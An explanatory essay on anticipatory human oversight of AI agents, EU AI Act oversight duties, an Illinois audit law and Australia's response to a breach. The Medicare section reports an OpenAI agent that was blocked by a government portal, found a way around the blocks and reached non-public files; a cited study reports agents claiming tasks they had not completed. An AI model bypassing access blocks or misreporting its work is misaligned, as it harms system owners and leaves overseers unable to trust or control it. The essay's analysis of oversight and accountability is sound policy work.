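Overseers, unlike operators, also work before and after a machine acts. This matters most for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by planning and carrying out many steps on their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains how people could control such programs without watching every step. In its main example, Helen, who leads a research group, lets an agent handle her correspondence. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention.

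### Why Helen cannot review every step

The agent handles dozens of items an hour. Suppose it handles 240 a day and Helen needs a minute to check each one, so that checking takes her four hours. If she could deal with each item herself in 90 seconds, the same work would take her six hours, so the agent saves her only two. If she spends less than a minute on each check, she will soon be approving messages she hasn't read.

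Helen could also check every item carefully and still miss a problem. Suppose ten students, ten collaborators and ten journalists ask for meetings in one week, and the agent turns away eight students, one collaborator and one journalist. Each refusal makes sense, because students tend to ask at short notice, when someone else already has the slot. Helen would approve each refusal on its own, but she has a duty to supervise her students and would object if she saw the pattern.

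Checking only the totals would let the agent work freely but miss the problem, because ten refusals out of thirty look reasonable. A monthly breakdown by type of correspondent would reveal it, but only after some students had gone weeks without supervision. Baum and colleagues give a second example, in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a colleague has a good reason to see it. One copy may be harmless, but half a dozen put confidential work into circulation, and Helen can't get them back.

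Both kinds of checking are *reactive*, because Helen responds to what the agent does. Baum and colleagues want to add *anticipatory* oversight, in which she decides beforehand how the agent may act. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. As a process becomes more automated, monitoring achieves less, and the supervisor has to do more of the work before and after the machine acts.

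Managers already delegate this way, by setting goals and judging results. But a human secretary learns from colleagues what matters in the group, and Helen can ask him whether he understands why a request is important. She can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to make her reasons explicit.

### The normative agenda

The document in which she does this is the *normative agenda*. It states the conditions under which the agent may act for her, in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later check its actions against. It typically contains four kinds of content:

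| Content | What it settles | What Helen might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Answer messages promptly, but put supervision before publicity |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group |
| Considerations | Which values and commitments matter when the rules don't settle a case | Students need regular contact with their supervisor |
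| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | Ask me before declining a fourth student in one week |

The escalation trigger brings reactive oversight back where it is useful. In the week described above, Helen would hear from the agent before the fourth refusal and could make time for the remaining students. But if she had worded the trigger as "ask me before declining the same student twice", the agent could have refused eight different students without asking her.

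A list of rules would not be enough, because a new fact can change how a rule should apply. The agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is also one of Helen's long-standing collaborators. She could never list every such exception, but if she explains why the rule exists, the agent can use that reason to judge unusual cases.

Many of the entries come from Helen's roles. She supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules, and has a contract with a funder. Baum and colleagues use these roles to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that tracking cannot show who controls a system if the reasons the system responds to apply to everyone. Anyone might have some reason to help a struggling student, but Helen has a particular reason because she is the student's supervisor. This answer works only where someone has such a role, a limit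 Baum and colleagues accept. Roles can also conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report. The agenda then has to give one role priority or require the agent to ask.

Writing an agenda does not by itself control anything. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into the agent, or impose external limits, such as a restricted network connection or an alarm that pauses the agent. Helen might tell the agent not to send out manuscripts, but she would be safer if it also had no access to the folder that contains them, because that limit would still work if the agent misunderstood her instruction.

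### The cycle of specification, action and inspection

Nobody could write a complete agenda at the first attempt, so Helen specifies one, lets the agent act, inspects the results, revises the agenda and repeats the cycle. Inspection can reveal a commitment she never wrote down, such as her commitment to her students, or cases in which the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. It also gives people affected by the agent a chance to object. She might check the day's work every evening and look for longer patterns with her students once a term.

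The cycle requires software that can represent reasons and exceptions (*articulability*), keep records in which a person can see patterns (*inspectability*), and apply changes quickly and reliably (*modifiability*). A million separate explanations that no human could read would not provide inspectability, even if each were correct.

One weakness of the cycle is that Helen learns partly from harm that has already happened. The first students the agent turns away are harmed, and later students benefit from what she learns. Baum and colleagues suggest that she could first test a draft agenda in simulations, which would catch some problems. For actions she can't undo, such as sending a manuscript, she would be wise to make the agent get her approval from the start and relax the rule later.

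### Four failures and who answers for them

Suppose a student goes two months without a meeting. Helen did not foresee each refusal, and could not have without giving up the benefit of the agent. Baum and colleagues therefore ask whether her agenda was adequate for someone in her position, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required. They distinguish four ways oversight can fail. The provider is the company that supplies the agent.

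| Failure | What goes wrong | In the student's case | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | Helen never mentioned students | Helen |
| Translation | The software does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | She mentioned students, but the software kept only "decline unimportant meetings" | Provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while acting | The agent had the instruction about students and declined them anyway | Provider |
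| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda | Helen skipped her checks, or the records were unreadable | Helen if she skipped them, the provider if the records were unreadable |

All four failures look the same to the student. An investigator could tell them apart by comparing what Helen wrote, what the software passed to the agent, and what the agent did. The investigator may well find both a mistake in the agenda, which would explain why the refusals began, and a failure of inspection, which would explain why they went on for two months.

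Harm can also occur without any of these failures. Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability to such cases, so Helen still owes the student an explanation. The provider may owe one too, and the student then has to decide whom to ask first. The account does not settle who should pay compensation.

The account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it can cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with each other, or an organisation in Helen's position. This limitation is serious because companies and public bodies also run agents, and theirs can do much more damage than Helen's.

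### The illusion of control and moral luck

An agenda and a schedule of inspections could create an illusion of control. Helen's department might keep a well-written agenda on file and tick a box every Friday without anyone reading the records. Baum and colleagues reply that a real agenda contains reasons, unlike a form written to satisfy a regulator, and that a real inspection looks for patterns. Helen also remains answerable whether or not she has done the paperwork.

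They concede that this makes the illusion easier to recognise but does not prevent it. Somebody also has to look for it. One useful sign would be whether inspections ever lead to revisions. If a year of inspections has led to none, either Helen's first draft didn't need any or nobody has been reading the records.

The objection from moral luck is that chance decides which omissions matter. Suppose Helen and a colleague write identical agendas that don't mention visiting researchers. No visitor writes to the colleague, but Helen's agent turns away someone who has crossed the world to see her. Helen seems to have done worse, although both made the same omission.

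Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts moral luck without removing it. They reply that Helen is answerable for what her agent does within her role however things turn out, so bad luck does not turn a reasonable omission into a fault. If she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, she has an excuse. They also think anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This is a good answer to the charge that Helen is blamed unfairly, but nobody will ever ask her colleague to explain the same omission. A reviewer who checked both agendas before any harm occurred would treat them equally.

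In practice, current agents may also not be good enough for this kind of oversight. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and others that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed, which would have misled an inspector who relied on their reports. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents need anticipatory oversight and the technology can't yet support it.

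### What EU law asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk AI systems between *providers*, who develop and supply them, and *deployers*, who use them. Programs that screen job applicants are high-risk, so Herbert's employer would have been a deployer when he used the biased hiring program. The driverless shuttle falls largely outside these rules, because only a few of the act's articles apply to vehicles and certain other products with their own safety legislation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026.

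The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the act as it stood after those amendments. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must build in safeguards, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseers to:

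- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for police and border control.

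The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

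Neither article applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit the provider's duties for some of these products if the safety laws for those products protect people at least as well.

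### Whether the split gives each duty to someone who can carry it out

Designers who allocate a duty have to check that a person has the time, information, skill and authority to fulfil it. The act covers information, skill and authority well. The provider knows the software best and must supply the information and the means to intervene. The employer can train its staff and give them authority, so it must do both.

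Neither article mentions time. An employer could give a trained and fully authorised person 200 applications an hour to check. A regulator could object that such oversight is not effective, or that the person lacks the necessary support, but the act sets no minimum time for each check.

Deployers may also misunderstand which duties are theirs. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the act reports that many of them look at the provider's obligations and conclude that the work is "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's impression, not a survey, but the mistake is easy to make when two parties share a task. If the deployer leaves oversight to the provider, staff who have a stop button won't be trained in when to press it.

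Duties can also pass from one party to the other, since a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Omnibus now requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known faults, which the new provider may need to meet its duties. This does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that converts the system anyway takes on the duties without that help, but it can avoid this by not converting it.

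Baum and colleagues think the articles can accommodate anticipatory oversight of high-risk agents. The deployer would write the agenda as part of its duties under Article 26, and Article 14 would require the provider to supply software that makes this possible. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification. If it did, a small firm that gave its agent careful instructions might acquire all the duties of a provider, so it would have a reason to give vaguer instructions.

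### Outside audit

So far, the people inspecting an agent have been the ones who run or supply it. They may overlook their own mistakes or prefer not to report them. Illinois addressed this problem in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York already regulated large AI developers, but that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits.

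Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that requires developers of the most advanced models to pay for an outside audit every year from 1 January 2028 if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of the previous year's revenue for any company that needs an audit, so such companies may worry more about bad publicity.

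According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. An auditor should discover if a company promised to read its agents' records every week and did not, but a company whose framework never mentioned the records could pass without reading them. Such an audit is therefore better at finding failures of inspection than failures of specification. But companies must publish their frameworks, so other people can point out what is missing.

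The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risks", such as a model that causes mass casualties by escaping its developer's control. An agent that quietly enters a minor government website would probably fall outside them. A yearly audit would also come too late to stop it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had been blocked and had found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.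 The government described the impact as relatively minor.

In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the main events:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the files |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
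| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security reports at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's advisers |
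| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and 5 more before the agency closed the portal.

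OpenAI and Services Australia both had a duty to prevent the breach. OpenAI chose to run an agent without its usual safeguards and let it reach government websites. Services Australia ran an outdated portal, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". The agency should have protected the portal better, but this does not reduce OpenAI's duty to keep its agent out. The published accounts do not show whether OpenAI failed to tell the agent to stop when a website denied it access, or told it to stop without making sure that it would. OpenAI is accountable in either case because it supplied the agent and set it to work.

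Both also had a duty to detect the breach. OpenAI had records of what its agent did, and Services Australia had logs of what happened on its portal. OpenAI was better placed because it knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. But it found the breach only in a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI said its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day.

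Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on 83 days, but it is only one case and the account comes from the company.

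The duty to stop the breach passed from OpenAI to Services Australia. While the agent was acting, only OpenAI could have switched it off, but it did not know there was anything to stop. Once the agent had finished, the remaining task was to close the weakness before anyone else used it. Only Services Australia could do that, but it did not know about the weakness until 11 September. OpenAI could have given it the missing information from 12 August at the latest, so this was not an agency gap. After reading the email, Services Australia took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem and close the portal. It could have taken the portal offline as a precaution while it investigated.

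Only OpenAI had a duty to notify Services Australia. No law set a deadline, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for Services Australia's technical staff. He accepted that it would have been better to send a warning with partial information. OpenAI also had better ways to send one than a public inbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the company formally told the government.

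Services Australia then had its own duty to tell the rest of the government. Its head of information security said the agency had first focused on verifying and containing the incident. That was a sensible priority, but a short message to the AI Safety Institute would not have delayed the work.

### What Australia decided afterwards

In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists a new AI safety regulator that can impose penalties and test models, and mandatory incident reporting within a set time. Companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to delay. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

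Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report, the offence would apply if a company's model does harm and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A company could meet this standard without predicting each of its agents' actions, but it could not excuse itself by saying that it never intended them.

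OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the breach, and HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether the agent broke the law.

By late November, the government had not announced how long companies would have to report an incident. A deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the day and a half that its email went unread. Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would also specify how companies must notify the government.
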